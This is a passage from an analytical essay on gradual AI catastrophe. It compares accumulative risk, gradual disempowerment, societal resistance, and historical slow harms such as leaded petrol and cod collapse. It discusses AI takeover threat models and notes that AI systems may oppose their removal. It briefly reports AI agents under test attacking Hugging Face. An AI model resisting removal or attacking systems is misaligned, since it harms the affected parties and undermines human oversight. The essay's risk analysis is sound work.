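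Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even become rich, but their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if AI replaces most human work. Absolute disempowerment also requires that owners and voters fail to keep enough property and legal protection to live on, and the paper gives less support for that assumption.

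### What an observer would see

The two hypotheses lead to very different expectations about what the years before a catastrophe would look like.

| | Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The news | Attacks, scandals and market shocks, with partial recoveries | Growth, new products and better public services |
| Incomes | Mass unemployment and extreme inequality | Possibly rising for years, through wages, investments or state payments |
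| Politics | Distrust, surveillance and disputes over basic facts | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and explain the law |
| Sign to watch for | Recoveries that become slower or less complete | A falling share of income, decisions and tax revenue that depends on people |
| The end | A trigger and then an obvious collapse | Possibly no event that anyone notices |

The signs to watch for are inferences from the two arguments, and neither paper shows that they would appear in time. Under accumulative risk, people would know that things were going badly but might treat each crisis as a separate problem. Under disempowerment, they might see nothing to complain about, so a society that had prepared only for accumulative risk could find the early stages reassuring. Both could also happen together, in a country that grows richer while it becomes more fragile and needs its citizens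 less.

### Why people might not recognise it

Nobody has ever lived in a state or an economy that could run without people. Many governments have seized property or committed genocide, but they all relied on human soldiers, workers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to see because implicit alignment has never been absent. An official looking to history for warning signs would find coups and famines, but no society that stopped needing its members. The lack of precedent is also a reason for Kulveit and colleagues to be less confident, because nobody has observed how harmful losing implicit alignment would be.

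Economic growth could hide the change too. An economy might produce 100 units a year, with people deciding how to use 60 of them. If some decades later it produces 1,000 units and people decide how to use 100, they command more than before, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. Whoever directs the other 900 units can outbid them for anything scarce. Gross domestic product would show the growth but not the fall in people's share, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues want separate measures of human influence.

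Wages might be misleading as well. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. A town has 100 workers and 300 robots, each able to do one task an hour, and a chair takes 20 tasks to make. Competition sets a worker's pay at what one more worker would add to production. When the robots can't do any tasks, one more worker adds a chair every 20 hours, so a worker earns a chair in 20 hours. Once the robots can do 10 of the tasks, workers concentrate on the other 10 and earn a chair in 10 hours. When the robots can do 14, workers earn a chair in 6 hours. Up to this point some robots are idle, because the town doesn't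 have enough people to do the remaining tasks.

Then the robots learn to do 16 of the tasks. All 300 robots are now busy, and some of the workers have to do the same tasks as the robots. One more worker adds no more than one more robot would, so a worker again needs 20 hours to earn a chair. Pay has fallen by 70%, even though robots still can't do 4 of the tasks.

Workers in this town would have had good reason to welcome automation until just before their pay collapsed. The collapse depends on robots continuing to learn new tasks and on there being enough robots to do them. If the robots had stopped learning at 14 tasks, the higher pay would have lasted. So rising wages neither show that a collapse is coming nor rule one out.

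The gains from each step also go to the person who takes it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, points out that early adopters of AI experience success, not disempowerment. A financial firm's AI trades better than its rivals' staff, and an AI adviser helps a politician win elections. Later, a company board might try to overrule its AI, see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy, and learn not to interfere.

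People may also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. Each student who avoids training as a loan officer, and each lender that stops teaching new staff, would be making a sensible choice. But if they all do so, there will soon be nobody to do the job without AI, even if AI would otherwise have needed years to match human loan officers.

Finally, people judge AI by standards they learn from their culture, and AI could change that culture. Kulveit and colleagues mention people who are already trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI. Suppose a generation grows up with AI friends, teachers and therapists, and sees nothing wrong with leaving most decisions to them. That generation may be right, but its approval would be weak evidence that it is, because those systems helped form its opinions. Society has slowly learned to be wary of spam and social media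 addiction, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will create new risks faster than people can learn to be wary of them.

### Crises that crowd out slow problems

Even officials who understood the problem might not have time for it. In the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments after AI has reached human-level ability. Systems that choose what people read, and are designed to hold their attention, favour sudden and emotional events. Politicians get credit for responding to these events and very little for preventing a problem nobody sees.

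Each emergency also takes staff and money away from long-term work. An economist hired to forecast slow risks keeps having to drop that work for the latest crisis, and eventually leaves. After enough crises, the government has few people left who could recognise a slow problem, so it relies more on AI, and the remaining staff get even less practice. Sahoo's argument ends with the AI systems still following the values people gave them at the start, while the institutions that might have revised those values have decayed.

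The argument is plausible, but the paper's mathematics adds little support. In its model, a government's capacity to question AI shrinks every year in proportion to how much it delegates, and shrinks further if that capacity goes unused. No term in the equation increases the capacity, so the model can only produce decline. The finding that ordinary safeguards merely delay the end largely follows from that assumption. Sahoo also tests the idea on American budgets, but treats $150 billion of spending on prevention in 2007 as about 86% of all federal spending, which was in the trillions.

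The two kinds of slow danger could interact. The cyberattacks and market crashes in Kasirzadeh's scenario are the sort of events that would dominate a government's agenda. A country busy with visible AI accidents might pay less attention to the steady transfer of decisions to AI, and might speed up that transfer by using AI to manage the accidents.

### Catastrophe as a single moment

The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe seems to exclude gradual catastrophes. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord calls it "a single decisive event" and contrasts it with a combination of events that is bad only in total.

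Part of this disagreement is about words. A permanent loss of human control would be just as bad if it took thirty years, whatever anyone called it. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains a decisive event, the attack on the power grids, but it is decisive only because of what happened in the years before it. Gradual disempowerment might also have a decisive moment, the last point at which people could still have turned back, and they might pass it without noticing. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord himself has described climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up.

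A better version of the objection is about when a long run of bad changes becomes permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. But they say that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A lender that has automated 90% of its decisions could still hire and train new loan officers, perhaps within a few years.

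Those who expect gradual harm do give reasons why reversal could become impossible. People may depend on automated companies for food and energy, the AI systems may oppose any attempt to remove them, and a state with automated police may not need to listen to its citizens. But none of these writers says how far delegation would have to go before this happened, and Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds as an open question. The objection therefore identifies the least supported part of the gradual view, though it doesn't refute that view.

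### AI that is loyal to its users

One possible reason not to worry about gradual disempowerment, according to 80,000 Hours, is that advanced AI would help people deal with it. If developers succeed in building AI that faithfully serves whoever uses it, that AI could show the lender's committee in the first year where the trend was heading. It could also draft an agreement between forty lenders to limit automation, and check that each kept to it. It is hard to see why a company's owners would lose out if the AI running it was really working for them.

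This is a good reply to Christiano, whose story is explicitly about what happens if developers fail to build such AI. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that society could drift away from human interests while every AI system did what its user asked. The lender's adviser might warn that the whole industry was forgetting how to judge a loan, but it would also have to say, truthfully, that the lender would lose customers if it stopped alone. The lender would therefore carry on despite understanding the danger.

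An AI loyal to a company's owners also does little for people who own no shares. A lender that expected to lose from a limit on automation could use its own loyal AI to lobby against the limit. Users' wishes may change too. Committee members who had never known lending without automation might never ask to see the trend, and an AI adviser that only did what they wanted might not insist on showing it to them.

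The objection is strongest on coordination. Competition traps the lenders because agreements are hard to negotiate and enforce, and AI could make both much easier. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. This would be enough only if people had and trusted these tools before the companies that benefit from automation became too powerful to bind. It also depends on whether AI helps groups restrain themselves more than it helps their members compete, and neither side has evidence about that.

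### The pace of AI progress

AI might improve too fast for gradual harm to matter. If it went from useful assistant to superintelligence within a year or two, there would be no time for decades of erosion, and the main danger would again be a sudden takeover. Christiano concedes much of this. His story assumes that AI is widely used throughout society, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves. He writes that with fast enough progress he would expect something closer to the stereotype of sudden takeover that he began by rejecting, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory.

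The objection is stronger in 2026 than when he wrote, because AI systems can now complete long pieces of technical work with little supervision. But it mostly challenges the idea that diffuse harm would be slow, since Critch argues that processes like the production web can arise at any speed.

Faster change is easier to notice, provided that people don't shorten the period over which they compare. Suppose the lender's automated share rises by 2 percentage points a month instead of 2 a quarter, so that it goes from 10% to 90% in 40 months instead of ten years. If the committee still meets every quarter, it sees a rise of 6 points each time, and its rule to investigate anything above 5 applies at the first meeting. If it starts meeting monthly to keep up, it sees a rise of 2 points each time and the rule never applies. But faster change also leaves people less time to act once they have noticed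 it, and retraining staff or agreeing on a national limit could easily take most of those 40 months.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI improves faster than that ability. They also point out that there is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap, that a widening gap does not prove control is already inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Rapid progress is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't show which kind of catastrophe is more likely.

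That depends partly on how quickly people put AI to use. A system might be able to judge loans well for years before most lenders adopt it, because they have to satisfy regulators, replace equipment and win customers' trust. If capabilities advance far enough ahead of adoption, a takeover could happen before society has handed much over to AI. If no takeover happens, lenders and everyone else will eventually adopt much more capable systems than they would have under slower progress, and will have more reason to hand over whole jobs at once.

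## The case that societies notice slow harms and correct them

According to the third view, real societies are less passive than those in the stories of gradual harm, where hardly anyone fights back. The lender's loan officers, for example, leave without a strike, and no politician wins votes by promising to rehire them. In practice, people have often resisted new technology, and governments have dealt with several harms that took decades to build up, though usually late.

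### Resistance that the gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues contain only positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same, as when a company spends its profits on weakening the rules that limit them. Negative feedback works against a change, the way a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. There would be negative feedback if borrowers became angrier as the lender automated more decisions, and their anger forced it to hire staff again.

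Jedlička's charge is a little too strong. In Kasirzadeh's account, societies partly recover after each crisis, and Kulveit and colleagues explicitly ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. But Jedlička is right that neither work says much about who would oppose AI or how they might win. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only briefly, and Jedlička objects that they assume an AI-equipped security force would contain it.

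Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. The first is interpretation, meaning that people respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, he thinks whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them. Opposition could therefore start long before the harm is large. It could also fail to form when people have no story to tell about the harm, as when a lender automates a little more each quarter and never dismisses anyone.

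People who share an interpretation may then organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but he thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may organise better because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to organise to defend it.

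Jedlička adds that a movement's ideas can spread quickly even when the grievance behind them grows steadily, citing the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model. Suppose that one of 100 loan officers will protest alone, another will join once there is one protester, another once there are two, and so on up to one who waits for 99. All 100 end up protesting. If the second officer waits for two protesters instead of one, the protest never grows beyond the first, although the officers are almost as unhappy as before. A slow harm could therefore provoke a sudden reaction after years of quiet or, for trivial reasons, no reaction at all.

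Institutions also matter, because some early choices are hard to reverse, such as the standard width of railway tracks that Britain adopted by law in 1846. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to modify, to have similarly lasting effects. This is less reassuring than his other mechanisms, because a society can also get stuck with a bad choice. His more useful point is that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds. A country that kept its human loan officers would show the others what they had given up, and might even help them train replacements.

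The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached to robots within days and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers, even though the robots couldn't speak. But when people feel that a freedom they value is threatened, they often try to regain it, which psychologists call reactance. One person could therefore grow fond of an AI carer while another rebels against the same one. Reactance may also be weaker against slow harm, because people have to notice a loss before they can resent it.

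Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", an abrupt social change that is caused by people expecting very advanced AI and may happen before such AI exists. He makes a good case that a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely than the scenarios suggest, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

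### Slow adoption as time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions can adapt along the way. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. A sudden leap in methods may do little to speed up the later stages.

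Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the productivity statistics showed little benefit from it. Factory owners gained a lot only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations were also cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on doctors who had spotted the illness first.

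The 2024 figures are old by AI standards. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation could come too late if people adopted AI quickly in consequential work, and they call the adoption rate a key measure to track.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell that the product was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harms from social media are extremely hard to attribute to the product, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on automated recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Lending probably belongs with social media, because a borrower whom the system wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. Even in transport, they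 note, manufacturers weren't considered responsible for safety in the early decades of the car.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, its most important risks include slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. They want governments to monitor how people use AI, require reports of failures and protect whistleblowers, because they think societies correct harms through such work.

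One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from those brought by earlier technologies. This is a fair objection, because electricity did not enable factories or governments to run without people.

There is also a simpler difficulty, which is that extra time helps only if people use it. The lender's committee had ten years.

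### Leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects histories of harms that governments were slow to stop. The second volume includes Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Leaded petrol is a good test of the third view because experts predicted both the harm and the slow response to it.

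In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound prevented it. In 1922 the chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered this, since lead poisoning often builds up from tiny daily amounts. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. He said the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

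Then, in October 1924, five workers at one plant died within about a week and another 35 developed severe symptoms. Newspapers carried pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted there that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger.

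A health official who was also a paid consultant to the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, replied that the public had used leaded petrol for 27 months without any known poisonings. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage staff and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said research must continue. The Public Health Service never did the research. For the next 40 years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive.

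By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, saying it was entirely safe. A blend of petrol and alcohol had performed almost identically in government tests in 1933, but nobody published the report. Leaded petrol spread across the country in little more than a decade, and the authorities took several more decades to act. They had plenty of time, but for most of that time they had no independent measurements.

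The industry's scientist, Robert Kehoe, used a mistaken baseline. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, whom he treated as unexposed, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected, he tested people in a remote Mexican farming village and found lead there too. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and not very harmful. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists found that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as they had before the industrial revolution. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, presents the geochemist Clair Patterson as Kehoe's great opponent.

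Luck also helped, because American cars were getting catalytic converters to reduce other kinds of pollution, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency feared that later converters might not need platinum, so it also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds. The industry fought these rules as far as the Supreme Court and lost. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of leaded petrol to 1986 in the United States and 2000 in Europe.

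Children's blood lead fell quickly once there was less lead in the air, so the correction worked. But the damage to those already exposed was mostly permanent. A rough calculation in the magazine The Nation (2000) found that petrol exposed about 68 million young children to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987, a figure its author considered conservative.

### Ozone, tobacco and cod

The table compares leaded petrol with three other slow harms. The dates of "decisive action" are partly a matter of judgement. For tobacco, the table uses the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, which gives a delay of 14 years. Using 2005, when the global tobacco treaty came into force, would give a delay of 55 years.

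| | Leaded petrol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Tobacco | Northern cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922, from a chemist | 1974, from two chemists | 1950, from studies of lung cancer patients | 1986, from inshore fishers and their advisers |
| Decisive action | US reductions from the 1970s | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | US Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Canada closes the fishery, 1992 |
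| Delay | About 50 years | 13 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| Harm meanwhile | Damage to children's brains | A thinner ozone layer and a higher risk of skin cancer | Millions of early deaths | Collapse of the stock; about 30,000 people out of work |
| What made it visible | Comparison with pre-industrial lead levels | The hole over Antarctica | Comparison of smokers with non-smokers | Surveys that found very few fish |
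| Who or what obscured it | Manufacturers and the scientists they paid | Manufacturers who disputed the theory | Cigarette companies | Officials' optimistic estimates of the stock |

The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, is the best evidence for the third view. Midgley also invented the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFC production.

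Ozone depletion was easier to stop than most slow harms. Few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. A treaty also limited them all, so a company that cut production did not simply lose customers to a rival. Although the ozone had been thinning for years, most people heard about it as a single alarming discovery. The case shows that countries can stop a slow, diffuse harm, but they acted on this one when it looked sudden.

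Tobacco had no such moment, and lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking, but statisticians still found the link because many people had never smoked and could be compared with those who did. Kehoe had no comparable group, since everyone he tested had already absorbed lead. The same problem could arise with AI if every lender automates at about the same time, which is another reason differences between countries could be valuable.

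Societies were slow to act on smoking even after good evidence linked it to lung cancer. In 1954, American cigarette companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers that cast doubt on the link and promised research. A 1969 internal memo at one of the companies contained the line "Doubt is our product". Restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places took decades more. Tobacco still kills millions of people a year, so the correction remains incomplete.

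The collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador is the strongest evidence against the third view, even though the delay was the shortest. Inshore fishers complained in the 1980s that their catches were falling. Government scientists relied partly on how much fish the large trawlers caught per hour, which was a poor proxy for the size of the stock because the crews had better and better equipment and could go on finding the remaining shoals. The fishers' own sense of a normal catch may also have drifted. By the time Canada closed the fishery, very little of the stock was left. The government allowed small catches in some later years but did not formally end the closure until 2024.

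edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the collapse of Canadian fisheries among the cases in the agency's first volume. Six years would have been an excellent response time for leaded petrol, where the air cleared soon after the lead was gone. It was too long for the cod. What matters is whether people act before the damage becomes hard to reverse, and a long record of late corrections is reassuring only about harms that can wait.

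In most of these cases, somebody noticed early. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the first volume, which concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. If that is right, better monitoring would not have been enough to protect these people. The third view gives better reason to expect that someone will notice a slow harm than that governments will act on the warning.

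### False alarms and unnoticed harms

A society that acted on every warning would catch more slow harms, but it would also ban many harmless things. To find out how often this happens, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a risk that wasn't real. They accepted only four as false alarms: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

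About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and another third were still undecided. In most of the rest, either regulators had never acted, or the critics had defined the risk too narrowly or ignored a trade-off with another risk. Of the real risks and false alarms combined, about one in eight was a false alarm.

That count depends heavily on the definition. A case counts only if regulators acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Such evidence is hard to get. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

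Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes scares that did harm without any regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many parents to refuse the vaccine. The count also leaves out excessive reactions to real risks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, whose local dangers provoked a backlash that many people think severely limited its usefulness. The study is still good evidence that many complaints about false alarms are mistaken, but it can't establish what share of all warnings are false.

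The list of real harms has a similar gap, because it includes only those that somebody eventually noticed. Suppose one country suffers four slow harms and notices them all, while another suffers forty and notices four. Historians could credit both countries with the same successes, even though the second missed 36 harms. Jedlička also warns that although societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, this may be survivorship bias and is no guarantee with AI.

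The selection is also biased in the other direction, because the European Environment Agency chose the 14 cases in its first volume to illustrate late responses and was unlikely to include harms that regulators stopped early. We can't use the cases to estimate how often societies correct slow harms or how long they usually take. They are better evidence of what correction requires, such as independent measurements, a good comparison and a government willing to overrule the companies that profit.

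### The reaction to AI

People are already responding to AI. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage their training data. He also cites surveys in which the public is divided over how AI will affect jobs and how far to trust it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American state legislatures considered about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them.

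The best evidence for the third view is probably the 2023 strike by Hollywood screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Most of the change they feared had not happened yet, and no accident had prompted the strike. But the writers had a union, a clear interest and employers who still needed their work, and borrowers have none of these advantages when a lender automates.

It is harder to tell what prompted the calls in 2026 to pace frontier AI development, or that year's new state laws on AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An attack like this has a date, a victim and a developer to blame, so it is much more like the deaths at the lead plant than the lead in the streets. The calls and laws would be good evidence about slow harm only to the extent that people would have supported them without such incidents.

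A law's content is a better indication than its date of whether it addresses slow harm. A rule that makes developers report dangerous failures responds to incidents, whereas a rule that makes lenders publish the share of decisions they automate would address gradual change. A law could contain both. A rule that responds to incidents may still help with slow harm if it creates a regulator with skilled staff and access to data, but it can also reduce the pressure to do more. After the expert committee reported on leaded petrol, the Ethyl Corporation quickly accepted a limit on how much lead each gallon could contain, and the government no longer felt much pressure to regulate.

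### Whether AI could weaken the means of correction

People who fear gradual harm can accept this history and still doubt that it will repeat. Past corrections depended on scientists, judges, officials and voters whom the companies did not fully control. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that independence and also to end implicit alignment, which is society's reliance on people's work. They add that because of this reliance, even the worst past regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Without it, a harmful system might last much longer.

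This reply holds only if it becomes harder for outsiders to establish that something is wrong. The companies behind leaded petrol dominated the research for 40 years without AI, and Patterson's side still won. AI companies may hold more of the relevant data than the Ethyl Corporation did, and critics may rely on those companies' products to analyse it. But AI also makes analysis cheaper for critics with little money. The reply therefore depends on control over data mattering more than cheaper analysis, which nobody has shown yet.

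People would also have to lose the ability to put pressure on those who ignore them. The screenwriters' strike had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. If AI wrote scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do and to keep control of important decisions, in which case workers would keep much of their bargaining power. The reply holds only if they are wrong about this across a large part of the economy, including government work. It could hold even if some workers were irreplaceable, because a few remaining specialists might have strong bargaining power but not want to use it for everyone else.

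The loss would also have to be geographically widespread. As long as some countries restrict AI and do reasonably well, people elsewhere can compare their own situation with a working alternative. Competition would have to force those countries to lift their restrictions, or leave them too poor or weak to influence others.

Above all, these losses would have to come before the public reaction. Jedlička expects the reaction first, since people are already responding to AI systems that don't exist yet. But Henderson and the fishers also warned early, and an early warning helps only if enough people act on it while they still have some power over the outcome. The lender's staff could probably force a change while they make 90% of the decisions, but probably not once they make only 10%. A strike would stop being a serious threat somewhere in between, and it's possible that neither the staff nor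 the lender would know when.

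## Why steady change is hard to see

A few people noticed early that leaded petrol was dangerous and that the cod were disappearing, but most didn't. Even careful people can miss a gradual change that is large, unpleasant and right in front of them. One important reason is that they compare the present with the recent past.

### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used Twitter to find out what weather Americans consider normal. The researchers collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and selected those containing weather words. People post more about weather they find unusual, so the number of weather posts in a county shows roughly how remarkable people there found that week's temperature.

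The researchers compared each week's temperature with the average for the same county and time of year in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed or cooled a lot since then and others had hardly changed, so they could test whether people respond less to unusual temperatures after years of them. They also allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

In cold weather, a week 3°C colder than the 1980s average prompted extra comment where such weeks were new, but not where people had already had them for more than five years in a row. People's idea of normal came from the weather of 2 to 8 years earlier, especially 2 to 4 years earlier. Comment on unusually hot, humid weeks faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

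People might have stopped commenting because of adaptation, if warmer coats and better heating had made the cold bother them less. Or they might have stopped because of normalisation, meaning they had come to expect the cold but disliked it as much as ever. The number of weather posts falls in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

Moore and colleagues therefore looked at the mood of the posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after 5 to 10 years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the false story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it dies.

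If borrowers stop complaining about the lender's automated refusals, the system may have improved, or borrowers may have come to expect a computer to refuse them. To know which, the lender would need a separate measure of the harm, such as how many people who could have repaid a loan are turned away.

The evidence for normalisation is good but indirect. The researchers measured mood by the positive and negative words in people's posts, but people may have adapted in ways that protected their health without improving their mood. Posts also show only what people thought worth mentioning. Some people may have stopped noticing that the week was cold, while others may have noticed but thought it too ordinary to mention.

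### What a moving baseline does to a steady trend

The Twitter results describe a moving baseline, and Moore and colleagues give a formula for it. If T(t) is the temperature in year t, the baseline B(t) is a weighted average of the temperatures 2 to 8 years earlier:

B(t) = w₂T(t − 2) + w₃T(t − 3) + … + w₈T(t − 8)

The weights add up to 1. The weight for each past year depends on how strongly that year's temperature reduced comment on the same temperature today. The change people feel is today's temperature minus the baseline, T(t) − B(t).

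Now suppose the temperature rises by the same amount, b, every year. The temperature k years ago was then lower than today's by b × k, and the felt change is

T(t) − B(t) = b × (2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈)

The part in brackets is the average lag, meaning how far back the baseline reaches on average. The year t no longer appears, so the felt change stays the same however long the trend has been running. If warming is 0.03 degrees a year and the average lag is 4 years, the felt change is 0.12 degrees in both year 10 and year 50, even though total warming has grown from 0.3 to 1.5 degrees. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide a difference that small.

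The lender's committee did the same calculation, comparing each figure with the previous quarter's, so it always saw a rise of 2 points. A comparison with the figure from four years earlier would have shown a rise of 32 points. A moving baseline is therefore less of a problem for people who remember much older figures.

The table compares three kinds of change, on the simplifying assumption that people compare each year with the year four years before.

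| | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise of 0.03 a year: change since the start | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Steady rise: felt change | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Single jump of 1.5 in year 30: change since the start | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Single jump: felt change | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Growth of 10% a year from a level of 1: change since the start | 1.6 | 16 | 116 |
| Growth of 10% a year: felt change | 0.8 | 5.5 | 37 |

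The steady rise and the jump end at the same level. The total felt change over all the years is also the same, since the jump feels like 1.5 degrees for four years and the steady rise feels like 0.12 degrees for fifty years, and both add up to 6. But if people act only when something feels at least half a degree out of the ordinary, they have four years to respond to the jump and never respond to the steady rise. The jump also eventually becomes normal, so a sudden harm that people don't deal with quickly may last as long as a slow one.

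Growth by a fixed percentage is different because the felt change increases along with the level. A quantity that grows by 10% a year is always 46% higher than it was four years earlier. People should therefore notice exponential growth eventually, but they may not have long to act then, because at that rate the quantity doubles about every seven years.

This assumes that people respond to the absolute size of a change. If they respond to percentages instead, exponential growth feels the same every year, while a steady rise feels smaller each year. The lender's automated share grows by 80% in its first year, from 10% to 18%, but by only about 10% in its last, from 82% to 90%. The Twitter study can't show which way people respond to changes in things like market shares, because it measured only temperature.

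Both kinds of growth could happen together with AI. The abilities of AI systems might grow exponentially for some time, while the share of decisions people hand over to them rises by a few percentage points a year. (A share can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%.) People might then be alarmed by AI's abilities but hardly notice how many decisions they had already handed over.

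Moore and colleagues applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010, but stayed only slightly above zero throughout the century relative to the moving baseline. On average, 26% of years would have felt cooler than normal.

The projection assumes that people late this century will update their idea of normal as quickly as Twitter users did around 2015. It also covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to, and that extreme heat beyond the range of their data could have effects their model leaves out.

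It is less certain whether this changes people's opinions. In a first, simple test, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how a county's recent temperatures compared with the moving baseline, even after accounting for the county's warming since the 1980s. But people also learn about the climate from scientists and the news, so someone who no longer finds the weather strange may still believe the climate has changed.

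### Gradual change that looks like noise

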